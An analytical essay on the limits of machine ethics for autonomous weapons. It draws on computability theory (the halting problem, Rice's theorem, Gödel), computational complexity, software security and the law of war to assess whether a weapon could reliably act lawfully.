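In the first case, the trolley is heading for a group of children, and you can switch it to a track where it would badly injure some workmen. Neither option is right, although philosophers can argue about which is the lesser evil.

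The second version has a right option. The switch is set to an abandoned track where the trolley will slow down harmlessly, but a notorious villain stands beside the switch, ready to send the trolley towards the workmen. You can stop her only by shooting her. At that moment she is deciding to give up crime, so you should not shoot. You cannot know this, because the future depends on a choice she could still make differently.

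In the third version, she is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted solid. The outcome does not depend on her free will. Shooting her would still be pointless, and you would still make the wrong choice, because you don't know about the rust.

The fourth version supplies the missing information. The same villain, who says she has reformed, wrote the software for the railway's new automatic switch. She gives a robot guard the complete source code. The guard must keep her in custody if any input would make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working, and must otherwise release her. The code alone determines the right answer. In a stricter variant, she also promises that the software always finishes quickly. Englert and colleagues prove that even then, no algorithm gives the right answer for every program she might hand over.

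Englert and colleagues acknowledge that people would do no better than robots in the first three cases. Only the fourth case is specifically about computers, and they deliberately leave open whether a human guard could always choose correctly in that case.

### Why no program can solve the halting problem

The proof relies on a theorem that the British mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish their work and stop, while others get stuck in a loop and run for ever. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, which of these will happen. Turing showed that it is undecidable, and the proof takes only a few steps:

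1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker, H. Given the text of any program B and any input y, H always finishes. It answers "yes" if B would eventually stop on y, and "no" if B would run for ever.
2. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program B, D asks H whether B would stop if its input were its own text. If H answers "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "no", D stops.
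3. Run D with its own text as the input.
4. If D stops, H must have answered "no", meaning that D would not stop. If D runs for ever, H must have answered "yes", meaning that D would stop. H is wrong in both cases.
5. A perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

There is nothing exotic about giving one program the text of another, since compilers do it all the time.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but a checker can still be right about many programs. For example, a program with no loops always stops, and software can easily confirm that it has none. Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) therefore goes too far in claiming that the only way to find out whether an algorithm will reach a solution is to run it, since that is true of only some programs.

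It is also easier to establish that B stops than that it never will. Anyone can run B and see whether it stops, but if it is still running after a year, it may or may not stop later.

Englert and colleagues add that undecidable problems are extremely common. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle put all programs in a numbered list. The yes-or-no problems about strings are too numerous for any such list, so most of them have no algorithm. This is less worrying for weapons because most of those problems also have no finite description, so nobody could ever ask a weapon to solve one.

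### From halting to a hidden line of code

The guard needs to know whether the software in a railway switch could ever run one particular instruction, the one that sends a trolley towards the workmen. The guard does not need to know whether the software stops, because it is supposed to keep running. Real software does contain such dormant code. Englert and colleagues mention computer viruses that wait for a certain date, and German state spyware with functions that would have violated the constitution if anyone had activated them.

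Their Proposition 10 states the problem exactly. The checker receives a program A, a marked line i in that program, and a number c. It also has a guarantee that, on every binary input of length n, A stops within

c·n + c

steps. The question is whether any input makes A reach line i, and the proposition is that this problem is undecidable.

The guarantee corresponds to the villain's promise that her software is fast. If c is 10, an input of 1,000 bits takes at most 10,010 steps, so every run finishes. The problem is still difficult because there are infinitely many inputs.

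The proof is a reduction that turns every halting question into a question about a marked line. For any program B and input y, it constructs a program A that stores y permanently. Given an n-bit input, A ignores the bits' values and simulates the first n steps of B on y. If B stops within those n steps, A jumps to line i and then stops. Otherwise, A stops at a different line. The simulation needs an efficient step counter to stay within the time limit, and such counters exist.

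Suppose that B stops at its 5,000th step. Every input shorter than 5,000 bits takes A to the harmless line, and every input of 5,000 bits or more takes it to line i. If B never stops, no input takes A to line i. So:

some input makes A reach line i ⇔ B stops on y

A program that could always answer the question on the left could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So for some of the programs the engineer might submit, any robot guard will either give a wrong answer or never reach one. If it never reaches one, an innocent engineer may stay in custody forever.

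### Drones that inspect other vehicles' software

Englert and colleagues then apply the problem to a future in which computers drive all road vehicles and vehicles link up by radio into convoys. A radical group tampers with the control software, and whole convoys crash, killing hundreds. The army responds with autonomous drones that land on suspicious cars, buses and lorries and read the autopilot's program. A drone must use deadly force to stop a convoy if the program is malicious, and must spare it otherwise. By Proposition 10, no drone can make the right choice in every case.

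Attacking a bus full of passengers is an odd example of a clearly right action, but the logic would be the same if the drone only switched off the engine. A more important difficulty is that the drone has an unusual job. Unlike the drone, Arkin's governor only evaluates short formulas about the proposed attack, using facts it already has, and never has to work out what an unfamiliar program might eventually do.

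The governor also avoids a second version of the problem, which concerns the weapon's own software. Englert and colleagues observe that their proposition supports the suspicion that a robot's moral behaviour may be hard to predict. No method can determine, for every possible control program, whether it will ever propose bombing a hospital. But the governor does not have to predict the proposal, because it can block it when it is made, provided that the robot recognises the hospital.

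Their most realistic example is about procurement. A defence ministry buys a network of weapons, many of whose components come from a single foreign company, and wants to check all the embedded software for sabotage. The ministry has to judge programs that an adversary may have written to deceive it, and no general algorithm can do this.

### How far the theorem reaches

Proposition 10 concerns a checker that has to be right about every program. It does not establish how often a good checker would fail on the programs that car makers or arms companies write. Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial. They also explain that replacing "every" with "most" is difficult because there are infinitely many programs, so any percentage depends on how one lists them. Even a change in the way a computer encodes text can alter that percentage drastically.

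The drone can also avoid killing innocent people by mistake. Suppose it works through the possible inputs in order, shortest first, and runs the autopilot's program on each. Every run ends because of the time guarantee. If some input leads to the harmful line, the drone will find it after a finite search. If none does, the search will go on for ever, so the drone can never clear a harmless vehicle. But if it fires only after finding a harmful path, it will never attack one either, as long as it has read the right code and somebody has correctly marked the harmful line. The remaining danger is that the drone may take so long to identify a malicious vehicle that the convoy crashes first.

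This makes the default very important. Arkin's governor holds fire unless every test succeeds. A drone with the same default would let some attackers through but would not attack the innocent by mistake. The robot guard at the railway has the opposite default and keeps the engineer in custody until it has cleared her. The same theorem applies to both machines, but an endless search would keep an honest engineer in custody and hardly affect an honest driver whom the drone is checking.

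If the inputs have a fixed length, the problem becomes decidable, because the checker can try them all. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs of 64 bits, or about 18 billion billion. At a billion a second, testing them would take about 585 years. A thousand computers could do it in about seven months, but each extra bit doubles the work, and a single image from an autopilot's camera contains millions of bits. However, there is usually another method besides trying every input. Only the length of the input matters in the program that Englert and colleagues use for their proof, so one test would cover all 2<sup>64</sup> inputs, though a competent saboteur would write a program that is harder to analyse.

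The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program running without new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. In principle, one could wait to see which happens, but 1,000 bits of memory allow about 10<sup>301</sup> states, so the wait could be impractically long.

None of this shows that people do better. A human inspector has no known method that works for every program, and would read the code far more slowly than the drone would. Englert and colleagues refute only the promise of a weapon that always acts morally. Arkin makes a weaker claim, that a robot could break the law less often than soldiers do, and no theorem about worst cases can settle it.

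Englert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their work makes "a strong case" for banning autonomous weapons. The theorem does little to support a ban, because it applies equally to computers in hospitals and cars. Their better reasons are political, including the fear that governments would excuse unlawful killings as "provably unavoidable" errors.

### Inspecting every robot, or asking for a proof

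Later work answers the complaint that the fourth trolley case is contrived. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, call the case "somewhat special" and prove a more general result. They show that an observer who can read a robot's program and watch the robot deal with other robots cannot always tell whether it will keep to a given set of legal or ethical rules.

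For ordinary programs, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't. But van Leeuwen and Wiedermann point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to robots, which interact continually with their surroundings and always produce some action in finite time. They therefore build a separate model of interacting robots. Much as Turing did, they assume the observer has a reliable test, then design a robot on which it must fail. If robots can use unlimited memory, no algorithm can serve as the test. Even if their memory is limited, no deterministic test works for all robots within feasible resources.

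This seriously limits anyone who has to judge every robot correctly. But a licensing authority doesn't have to do that. It can reject any robot whose maker fails to prove that the robot follows the rules.

Englert and colleagues themselves recommend such a system. They would require the maker of an intelligent machine to supply a specification, the software, and a proof that the software meets the specification. The proof would have to be readable by a proof-checking program such as Coq or Isabelle. Motherboard's *does the halting problem mean no moral robots* describes the theoretical argument as unsatisfying but this recommendation as potentially worthwhile.

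The recommendation is compatible with the theorem because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker checks whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an accepted rule. A proof has finitely many lines, so the check always ends. The developer still has to find the proof, but can make this easier by writing the software with the proof in mind, for example by giving every loop a maximum number of repetitions. However, the authority will turn away some harmless software because nobody has managed to prove it harmless.

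Proofs would help the drones too. If car makers attached a proof to each autopilot, a drone could check it and leave the vehicle alone. A missing proof would not justify an attack, since it shows only that nobody has supplied one. The army would need a milder response to vehicles without a proof, such as ordering them to stop.

A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. A maker might prove that an autopilot never runs a line of code marked as harmful, even though the car can still crash in some other way. For a weapon, somebody must translate "never attack civilians" into a statement about sensor readings and software labels. A proof that the software satisfies this statement does not show that the translation is correct.

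### The cost of finding the best action

Many problems that an algorithm can solve in principle would take too long in practice. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) takes problems that moral theories pose and examines how quickly the work of solving them grows as they get larger. In one, a robot tries to bring about the best outcome by making a plan from n possible actions. To make the problem easier, Stenseke gives the robot an imaginary oracle that instantly supplies the moral value of any plan.

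The robot still has to examine every combination, because two actions together may be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. That makes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 plans. If order matters, the number grows roughly in line with n!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. Order often does matter, since warning residents before a strike is very different from warning them afterwards. At a billion plans a second, the search would take this long:

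| Possible actions | Plans if order is irrelevant | Search time | Plans if order matters | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | Almost none | 64 | Almost none |
| 10 | 1,023 | A millionth of a second | 9,864,100 | A hundredth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | A thousandth of a second | 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 210 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 37 years | 2.3 × 10<sup>82</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>65</sup> years |

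Stenseke introduces the same calculation with the example of a salad bar and says that choosing among 60 ingredients would take 37 billion years, but the correct figure is 37 years.

Real robots have no oracle and must estimate the effects of their actions. One common tool is the Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. Computing exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Even approximating them is hard in general. From these and many similar results, Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and that designers should aim for the best that limited resources allow.

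Under Article 57, attackers only have to take feasible precautions, and a precaution that needs 210 years of computing is not feasible. Arkin's governor stops at the first acceptable attack instead of searching for the best one. The complexity results show why a machine with many options needs some shortcut of this kind, but they don't justify this one, because comparing all four of the drone's weapons would take hardly any extra time.

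Arkin's team chose first-order predicate logic, which can state rules about all or some objects. Stenseke cites a 1936 theorem, due to Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, that no algorithm can always tell whether a set of first-order formulas is consistent. A designer therefore has no method that can check every possible rulebook for contradictions. But applying a given rule to a finite list of detected objects is easy. If a rule concerns pairs of objects and the sensors have found 50 objects, the software has at most 2,500 ordered pairs to check.

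Stenseke cautions that a complexity analysis reveals little about a self-driving car's moral competence unless it accounts for that car's particular sensors, maps and software. The same must be true of a weapon. Stenseke's analysis also leaves out people who work with the machine. Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) reaches a conclusion that fits this evidence well and that Arkin could accept: machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, partly because of the limits of computation.

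### Gödel's theorems and moral codes

Some writers look for a limit in the incompleteness theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The first theorem, in its modern form, applies to any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic and has axioms an algorithm can list. In every such system, some sentence about numbers can be neither proved nor disproved. *Uncertainty, incompleteness, chance, and design* (2013) presents this result for Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers.

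People tend to drop the conditions of Gödel's incompleteness theorem when they apply it elsewhere. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) states it roughly, as the claim that a formal system cannot be both consistent and complete. In *On Incompleteness, Inconsistency and Moral Dilemmas*, Glendinning (2014) uses Gödel to argue that no moral code can be both consistent and complete, and that moral dilemmas are therefore inescapable. The philosopher Elad Uzan, in an essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, argues that incompleteness has deep consequences for ethics and for the design of AI systems that reason about it. He asks whether there could be true ethical propositions that no machine can prove.

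Gödel's theorem does not apply to a code whose only rule is "never fire", because the code contains no arithmetic. Such a code would be useless to an army, but it is consistent and answers every question about whether to fire. The theorem does not apply to the governor's prohibition on attacking cultural property either, for the same reason. Even a rule that counts casualties and compares the total with a limit needs only addition and comparison, which is too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply. In 1929 the Polish mathematician Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable.

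Gödel's theorem applies to a moral code that includes full arithmetic, but the unprovable sentence it supplies is about numbers. An argument about ethics would have to show that such a sentence settles a real moral question, such as whether a weapon may attack a particular truck. The gaps that trouble programmers are more ordinary, like the missing rule about tank crews who surrender, and a programmer can fill them.

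*Why are simple ethical laws unlikely to be true (NKS)?* quotes a more promising argument from the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. He doubts that simple principles such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics could govern AI systems, because the principles would have to perfectly constrain computation, which is "infinitely wild". He mentions Gödel, but his point is closer to Rice's theorem, because it concerns how hard it is to foresee everything a program may do. The argument has some force against predicting a weapon's conduct from a short list of principles, but less against a filter that checks each proposed attack as it arises.

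Mathematical results can also inform other fields without being presented as direct proof. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents its own impossibility results about language models. It offers Gödel's theorems only as a "historical analogy" and states that its results do not follow from his. Most moral arguments that draw on Gödel would be sounder with the same concession.

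*The Ethics of Logic* (Barcsák, 2025) discusses a 1951 lecture in which Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that nobody could ever solve. He did not claim to have proved the first alternative. His theorems do not determine which is true, so they give no reason to expect that a soldier would see a moral truth that a machine must miss.

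### Complex software and hijacked weapons

Theorems about all possible programs give little information about the faults in the software that engineers actually write. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, bases his objection on those faults. He is willing to assume that engineers will one day overcome the technical obstacles to a law-abiding weapon, but he argues that its software would be so complex that enemies could hack it.

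The argument begins with the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to consider what is relevant without working through everything irrelevant. Klincewicz uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot must fetch a battery from a room that also contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon with the battery on it, but the bomb is on the same wagon and blows up the robot. The engineers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot tries to set aside the irrelevant consequences, but the bomb explodes while the robot is still listing them.

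A weapon has to solve this problem in a street full of people, some of them disguised fighters. It also has to connect the symbols in its software with things in the world, which Klincewicz calls the representation problem. He objects that Arkin's convoy simulation hides both problems, since the aircraft simply "discriminates" the vehicles and "determines" that the order to attack applies. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Briggs supports the premise by arguing that a robot with quite simple ethical rules, in a quite simple setting, needs surprisingly complex abilities to obey them, including inferring what the people around it believe and intend.

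Klincewicz expects any solution to need an enormous program. Larger and more complicated programs tend to have more bugs, some of which attackers can exploit. In a buffer overflow, for instance, a program sets aside too little memory for incoming data, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can plant commands there and take control of the machine. A criminal or terrorist group could then turn the weapon on anyone. Klincewicz thinks this danger outweighs the benefit of replacing angry or exhausted soldiers, and that the only workable protection is never to deploy such weapons.

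He also finds a conflict in the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It required the weapons to be robust enough to minimise unintended attacks, which he thinks requires complex software. But complex software makes it harder to provide the safeguards against tampering that the directive also required.

The link between complexity and bugs is well supported, but Klincewicz's examples of hacked aircraft don't show that autonomy caused the hacking. Militants in Iraq recorded the video feeds of American Predator drones, and he suggests that hacking may explain the loss of an American RQ-170 stealth drone, though nobody knows for certain. People flew both aircraft by remote control. A remotely piloted weapon needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can attack whether or not the aircraft chooses its own targets.

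An autonomous weapon can operate without a communication link. Klincewicz considers sealing the weapon off from all communication, which would make it very hard to hijack, but he expects such weapons to be useful only in predictable places such as open desert or water. The Russian drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contacting an operator, yet their target was in a city. A hacker could not have taken them over by radio in flight, but nobody could have cancelled the attack either.

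Formal verification offers another partial defence. The part of the software that can block a strike may be quite small, and engineers could prove that it has no buffer overflows and that nothing else in the system can bypass it. The recognition software is large and would be much harder to protect, and an attacker who corrupted it could make a bus look like a tank.

Klincewicz admits in a note that his conclusion depends on a comparison of risks he has not made. He assumes that hijacked weapons would do more harm than soldiers who break the law. One point in his favour is that weapons running the same software share the same bugs, so an attacker who breaks into one may be able to take over all of them. Soldiers who commit crimes can incite others, but an enemy cannot redirect a whole battalion with a single message.

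## Why applying the laws of war may take more than rules

Even a weapon with perfect sensors, unhackable software and unlimited time to compute would need a correct account of what the law requires. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), a paper on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point argues that such an account is much harder to write than most people suppose. He has some sympathy with Arkin, and can hardly imagine a better moral reason for adopting these weapons than the hope of reducing avoidable harm. But he thinks Arkin's comparison with soldiers overlooks the fact that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it required of them, while machines generally did not when he wrote.

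### Commands, permissions and principles

Schieman points out that the word "rule" covers very different things. An instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" leaves nothing to interpret. A rule of chess lets a player castle in certain positions but doesn't require it. "Always treat people with respect" settles countless smaller questions about how to behave without listing them. The laws of war contain rules of all these types. The ban on attacking an ambulance that displays a red cross is fairly concrete, while the duty in Article 57(1) to take "constant care" to spare civilians is nearly as general as the duty of respect.

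Part of this difficulty is easy to handle, because deontic logic already distinguishes obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Generality is harder, because a computer cannot execute "take constant care" until somebody has broken it down into concrete instructions. Programmers who do this make a legal decision every time they choose which situations to include. The length of the program is not in itself an objection, because people already write operating systems, which Schieman notes can run to about 100 million lines of code made up of simple commands.

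### "All reasonable precautions"

Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires each side to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman objects that the rule's effect depends entirely on the word "reasonable". Depending on how strictly that word is read, the rule restricts a pilot severely or hardly at all. A pilot about to bomb a pier could circle once more to look for fishermen, but that would use fuel and give the enemy's gunners a second chance to hit her. The text doesn't settle whether she must circle. Elsewhere the same article uses "feasible", so a programmer would also have to decide whether the two words differ in meaning.

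Schieman cites work by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues, who report that people ordinarily judge what is reasonable by social norms and the details of the situation. Since norms vary between communities, Schieman expects the meaning of the rule to vary too.

Defining a word such as "reasonable" more closely tends to introduce other vague terms. Schieman finds this even with a rule he gives his young son, "Don't hit people". He probably means that the boy should never hit anyone who isn't physically harming him, but then he has to allow for threats, proportion and necessity. If he adds "unless it is strictly necessary", the rule is vague again. A programmer can settle the meaning by picking a test, such as requiring one extra pass whenever the aircraft has enough fuel and no enemy radar has locked on to it. The code is then precise, but it contains the programmer's reading of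 the treaty, and a court might read the treaty differently. A neural network could instead learn how "reasonable" is used from thousands of examples, but nobody would have written down the rule it followed.

### Rules that make sense only together

The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid soldiers "to kill or wound treacherously" members of the hostile nation or army. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare reads this as a ban on assassination and on offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive". Someone who had only the sentence itself might think instead of a soldier who shoots from under a white flag. Schieman concludes that nobody can apply such a rule without knowing the other rules and the practice around it. The accepted reading can also change over the years, so a programmer might have to recode the rule even though its wording had stayed the same.

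His other example concerns the wounded. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 establishes the red cross and red crescent as emblems that protect medical staff and vehicles. In counterinsurgencies, he writes, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on civilian vehicles without these emblems, even ones that seemed to be used for life-saving care. Fighters had often used similar vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a battle. Schieman considers these rules legally justifiable but recognizes that they work against the emblem's purpose of helping the wounded. Other lawyers may well dispute even their legality, because the same convention protects the wounded whatever they are travelling in.

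The governor combines rules crudely, letting any prohibition override any obligation. If the only vehicles its database protected were marked ambulances, it would not prohibit an attack on a pickup truck full of wounded fighters unless the robot could detect that they were wounded. If the robot could not, the order to engage enemy vehicles would count in favour of an attack.

Schieman accepts that machines might one day overcome these difficulties. He writes that nature has solved them in human beings, and that progress in AI has been so erratic that a solution might come far earlier than anyone expects.

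### Breaking a rule to save its purpose

In his essays for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, Dominique Lambert makes the stronger claim that a legal or ethical decision often requires stepping outside the rules to preserve their spirit. He relies on Aristotle's view that good practical judgement takes more than logical derivation from universal principles, and he doubts that deontic logic can fully model how a judge applies a general law to a particular case.

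Lambert gives no battlefield example, but one might be a twelve-year-old boy whom fighters force to carry ammunition to their machine gun. On a common reading of the law, he is taking a direct part in the fighting and loses his protection from attack while he does so. A sniper who sees that he is a terrified child may still decide not to shoot. She breaks no law by holding her fire, and she serves the law's purpose of sparing people who have no real part in the war.

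A programmer who heard about the boy could add a rule about children. Lambert would answer that another unforeseen case will follow, and that even a machine that invents new rules does so by following rules for inventing them. This last point is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows whether human creativity works in an entirely different way. But Lambert does establish that someone or something has to notice when a rule gives the wrong result, which requires some understanding of what the rule is for.

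A soldier who breaks the law by shooting a prisoner to prevent a later attack on civilians may also think he is serving its spirit. Lambert's argument is therefore most convincing when someone goes beyond the rules to spare a life, because the laws of war very rarely oblige anyone to fire.

He goes too far in suggesting that utilitarianism, because it works by calculation, is the only ethic programmers can really put into code. The governor's ban on attacking hospitals is a counterexample, since no military advantage can outweigh it.

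### Is the law a specification?

Many lawyers accept that no present machine can apply proportionality, but think that a future one might and that armies can test it when it arrives. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, thinks this concedes too much, because it treats the law as a finished specification that good enough engineers could implement. He argues that the law's value lies in what nobody can express in computational form, and that lawyers should defend the judgement of people who have to decide during a battle.

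Kalpouzos relies mainly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began arguing in 1965 that human understanding depends on bodily skills, needs and background knowledge that nobody could write out as symbols. The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Kalpouzos sides with another computer scientist, Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the question itself a "monstrous obscenity".

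He then claims that AI had not got beyond mechanical tasks and never could, but software has gone well beyond them since 2020. The claim that law is irreducible also does not help distinguish easy cases from hard ones, since it applies equally to a gun that shoots down missiles and a robot that patrols a market.

A warning he takes from the sociologist Harry Collins has held up better. Collins fears that people will "surrender" to stupid computers by assuming they have solved problems they haven't. For the laws of war, this would mean that officers gradually came to understand proportionality as whatever their software calculates. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a similar risk, that the protection of civilians will gradually weaken as armed forces substitute probabilistic outputs for the qualitative judgements the law requires.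 Neither fear depends on limits to what computers can do.

### Why proportionality has no formula

Suppose a programmer writes the ban on disproportionate attacks as an inequality. The weapon must not attack if

H > kA

where H is the expected harm to civilians, A is the anticipated military advantage, and k states how much harm each unit of advantage can justify. The treaty provides no unit for A and no value for k. Deaths are at least countable, but a commander can't measure the advantage of capturing a hill in deaths, or in anything else that would make the two sides comparable.

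H is also less simple than it looks, because it has to combine deaths, injuries and ruined homes, and somebody must decide how many ruined homes are as bad as a death. It also has to account for chance. One attack might be certain to kill five civilians, while another has a one-in-ten chance of killing fifty and otherwise kills nobody. Both average five deaths, but a careful commander might accept one and refuse the other. Lambert argues that software can calculate a risk but that the decision to accept it can't be translated into an algorithm. It would be more exact to say that an algorithm can apply any attitude to risk that people give it, but somebody has to choose the attitude.

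The military advantage of an attack depends on the commander's plan. Suppose destroying a bridge will probably kill six civilians. If an enemy brigade is about to cross it, the advantage may be very large. If the commander wants to send her own troops over it next week, destroying it would be a setback. If the attack is a feint to draw defenders away from another crossing, its value depends on whether the enemy believes it. A drone's camera would record the same bridge in each case. Her staff could enter the plan as data, but they would have to update it whenever she changed her mind.

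Comparing two attacks needs no value for k if one would kill fewer civilians and achieve more. Extreme cases are clear too, since nobody could justify flattening a full apartment block to kill one sentry. Most of the disagreement concerns cases in between, and Kalpouzos cites the legal scholar Adil Haque's view that it is "substantive, not semantic". People who agree about what "excessive" means can still disagree about whether six deaths are too many for this bridge, so a better definition would not help. Lawyers usually ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have reached the same decision, which allows more than one answer.

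If several answers are acceptable, a program needs only to stay among them, which helps the programmer a little. But somebody still has to choose how many deaths the program will allow, and that choice has to remain defensible as targets and plans change. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross insists that a person must make this choice. It notes that the treaty addresses some of the duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful.

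### Who made the governor's judgements

Arkin's governor does give an answer on proportionality, so somebody must have supplied the missing values. In the simulations, Arkin's team supplied all of them. In a real armed force, the work would probably be divided among several people:

| Setting | Who would probably fix it | The judgement it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty threshold τ | Whoever prepares the mission | How great a risk of killing the wrong person is acceptable |
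| A cemetery counts as a cultural landmark | Whoever prepares the map data | What the law on cultural property protects |
| The distance that counts as "proximity" | The programmers | How close to a landmark an attack may come |
| "Enemy convoys must be engaged" | The officers who write the rules of engagement | Whether convoys are worth attacking at all |
| Military necessity, from 1 to 5 | The planners who rate targets | What destroying this kind of target is worth |
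| The cells of the matrix | The designers and their legal advisers | How much civilian harm each level justifies |
| The meaning of "low" collateral damage | The designers and their legal advisers | How many deaths are few |

The threshold τ turns a probability into a decision that a man is a combatant, which is what Human Rights Watch warns about. Under Article 50, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the treaty gives no percentage for how much doubt is enough. Whoever sets τ at 0.95 has decided that a 5% chance of error is not enough doubt to treat the person as a civilian.

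The designers had to interpret the prohibition to apply it to the cemetery. Its full description gives only buildings and historic monuments as examples. A cemetery is not a building, and many cemeteries are not historic. The designers' reading is humane and may well be right. The description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the formula also blocks attacks on anything near it. A convoy that stops 150 metres from the cemetery gate is therefore safe if "near" means within 200 metres, but not if it means within 100 metres.

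In the convoy case, the bomb may kill the people in a taxi. The planner who rated convoys at level 2 didn't know about the taxi, and neither did the designers, who filled in the matrix without any particular war in mind. The officers who ordered attacks on convoys had only convoys in mind. Each of them made part of the judgement and the software combined the parts, but nobody asked whether killing the taxi's passengers would be excessive in relation to stopping this convoy.

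Deciding beforehand is normal and acceptable. The states that wrote the treaties did it, and so does every general who issues rules of engagement. People who decide in an office have time and legal advice, and they aren't under fire. The governor's settings are also fixed and in writing, so an investigator can find out what they were. A weapon that kept learning after launch would lose this advantage. The ICRC (2026) warns in a later position paper that users could not understand, predict or explain what such a weapon does, and that this might make it indiscriminate by nature.

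But a decision made beforehand can't take account of facts nobody foresaw. An officer who noticed the taxi might wait four minutes to see whether it drove away. The governor searches through weapons and release points but not times, so waiting isn't one of its options. Programmers could add that option, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

The arrangement also makes it harder to see who decided. Lambert argues in the Caritas in Veritate Foundation volume that "moral" software conceals the real decision-makers and their particular principles. An operator who reads that an attack is proportionate may suppose that the machine has weighed the lives at stake, when it has only looked up a value in a table. An army could reduce this danger by recording who chose each value and why, and showing this to the officer who launches the weapon. That officer could then reject a value that didn't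 suit the place or time.

### Tables, exceptions and refusals

Armies already use numbers to plan attacks, but people still judge whether the expected harm is acceptable. Staff officers estimate civilian deaths from tables of weapon effects, and some forces set a figure above which a strike needs a more senior officer's approval. An attack below that figure can still be unlawful, because the figure only determines who must judge it. Kalpouzos mentions that the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss have written distinction, proportionality and precautions as mathematical formulae. Schmitt and Schauss mean the formulae to inform the people who decide, and they caution against reducing targeting decisions to mechanical calculation. In the governor's matrix, by contrast, the proportionality test ends once the expected harm is within the permitted level. Defenders of coded rules can therefore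 cite military practice to support estimating harm by computer, but it is a poor precedent for letting a computer decide that the harm is acceptable.

Another reply concerns exceptions. In classical logic, a conclusion stands however many facts are added later, which suits mathematics better than law. Defeasible logic lets a stronger rule defeat a weaker one when both apply. Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention is a good test, because it contains an exception with a condition attached. A civilian hospital loses its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its humanitarian duties, but only after the enemy has ignored a warning. Let H(x) now mean that x is a hospital, U(x) that the enemy is misusing it in this way, W(x) that the enemy has ignored a proper warning, and E(x) that an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. As before, F A(x) forbids an attack on x and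 P A(x) permits one:

r1: H(x) ⇒ F A(x)

r2: H(x) ∧ U(x) ∧ W(x) ⇒ P A(x)

r3: E(x) ⇒ F A(x)

Rule r2 defeats r1, and r3 defeats r2. Suppose snipers start shooting from a hospital roof. Nobody has warned them yet, so only r1 applies and the weapon holds its fire. The attacker then gives them an hour to leave, and they stay. Rule r2 now applies too and defeats r1, so the weapon may fire. But if the attack would kill too many patients, r3 defeats r2 and the weapon must hold its fire again. The software handles all three cases without contradiction.

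This answers much of Schieman's point that rules depend on one another, at least where lawyers can list the rules and agree on their ranking, but it doesn't make the vague words more precise. Article 19 calls for a "reasonable" time limit where one is appropriate, so W(x) depends on the word "reasonable", as Article 57(4) does, and E(x) contains the whole problem of proportionality. Kalpouzos notes that even researchers who want to formalise law, such as Giovanni Sartor, recognise that judgements of context and quality are especially difficult.

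A cautious designer could avoid many of these problems by making the weapon refuse every unclear case. The law rarely requires an attack, so a refusal will seldom break it, and the designer needs no exact boundary for "excessive" if the weapon stays well away from it. This is the best of the replies, but it has two weaknesses. First, the weapon must recognise that a case is unclear, and the governor would not flag a military funeral on an open road. Second, a weapon that refuses often is of little use where most cases are unclear, and commanders who need results will be tempted to lower its thresholds. A refusal can also lead to deaths if the weapon's task is to protect a checkpoint from suicide bombers.

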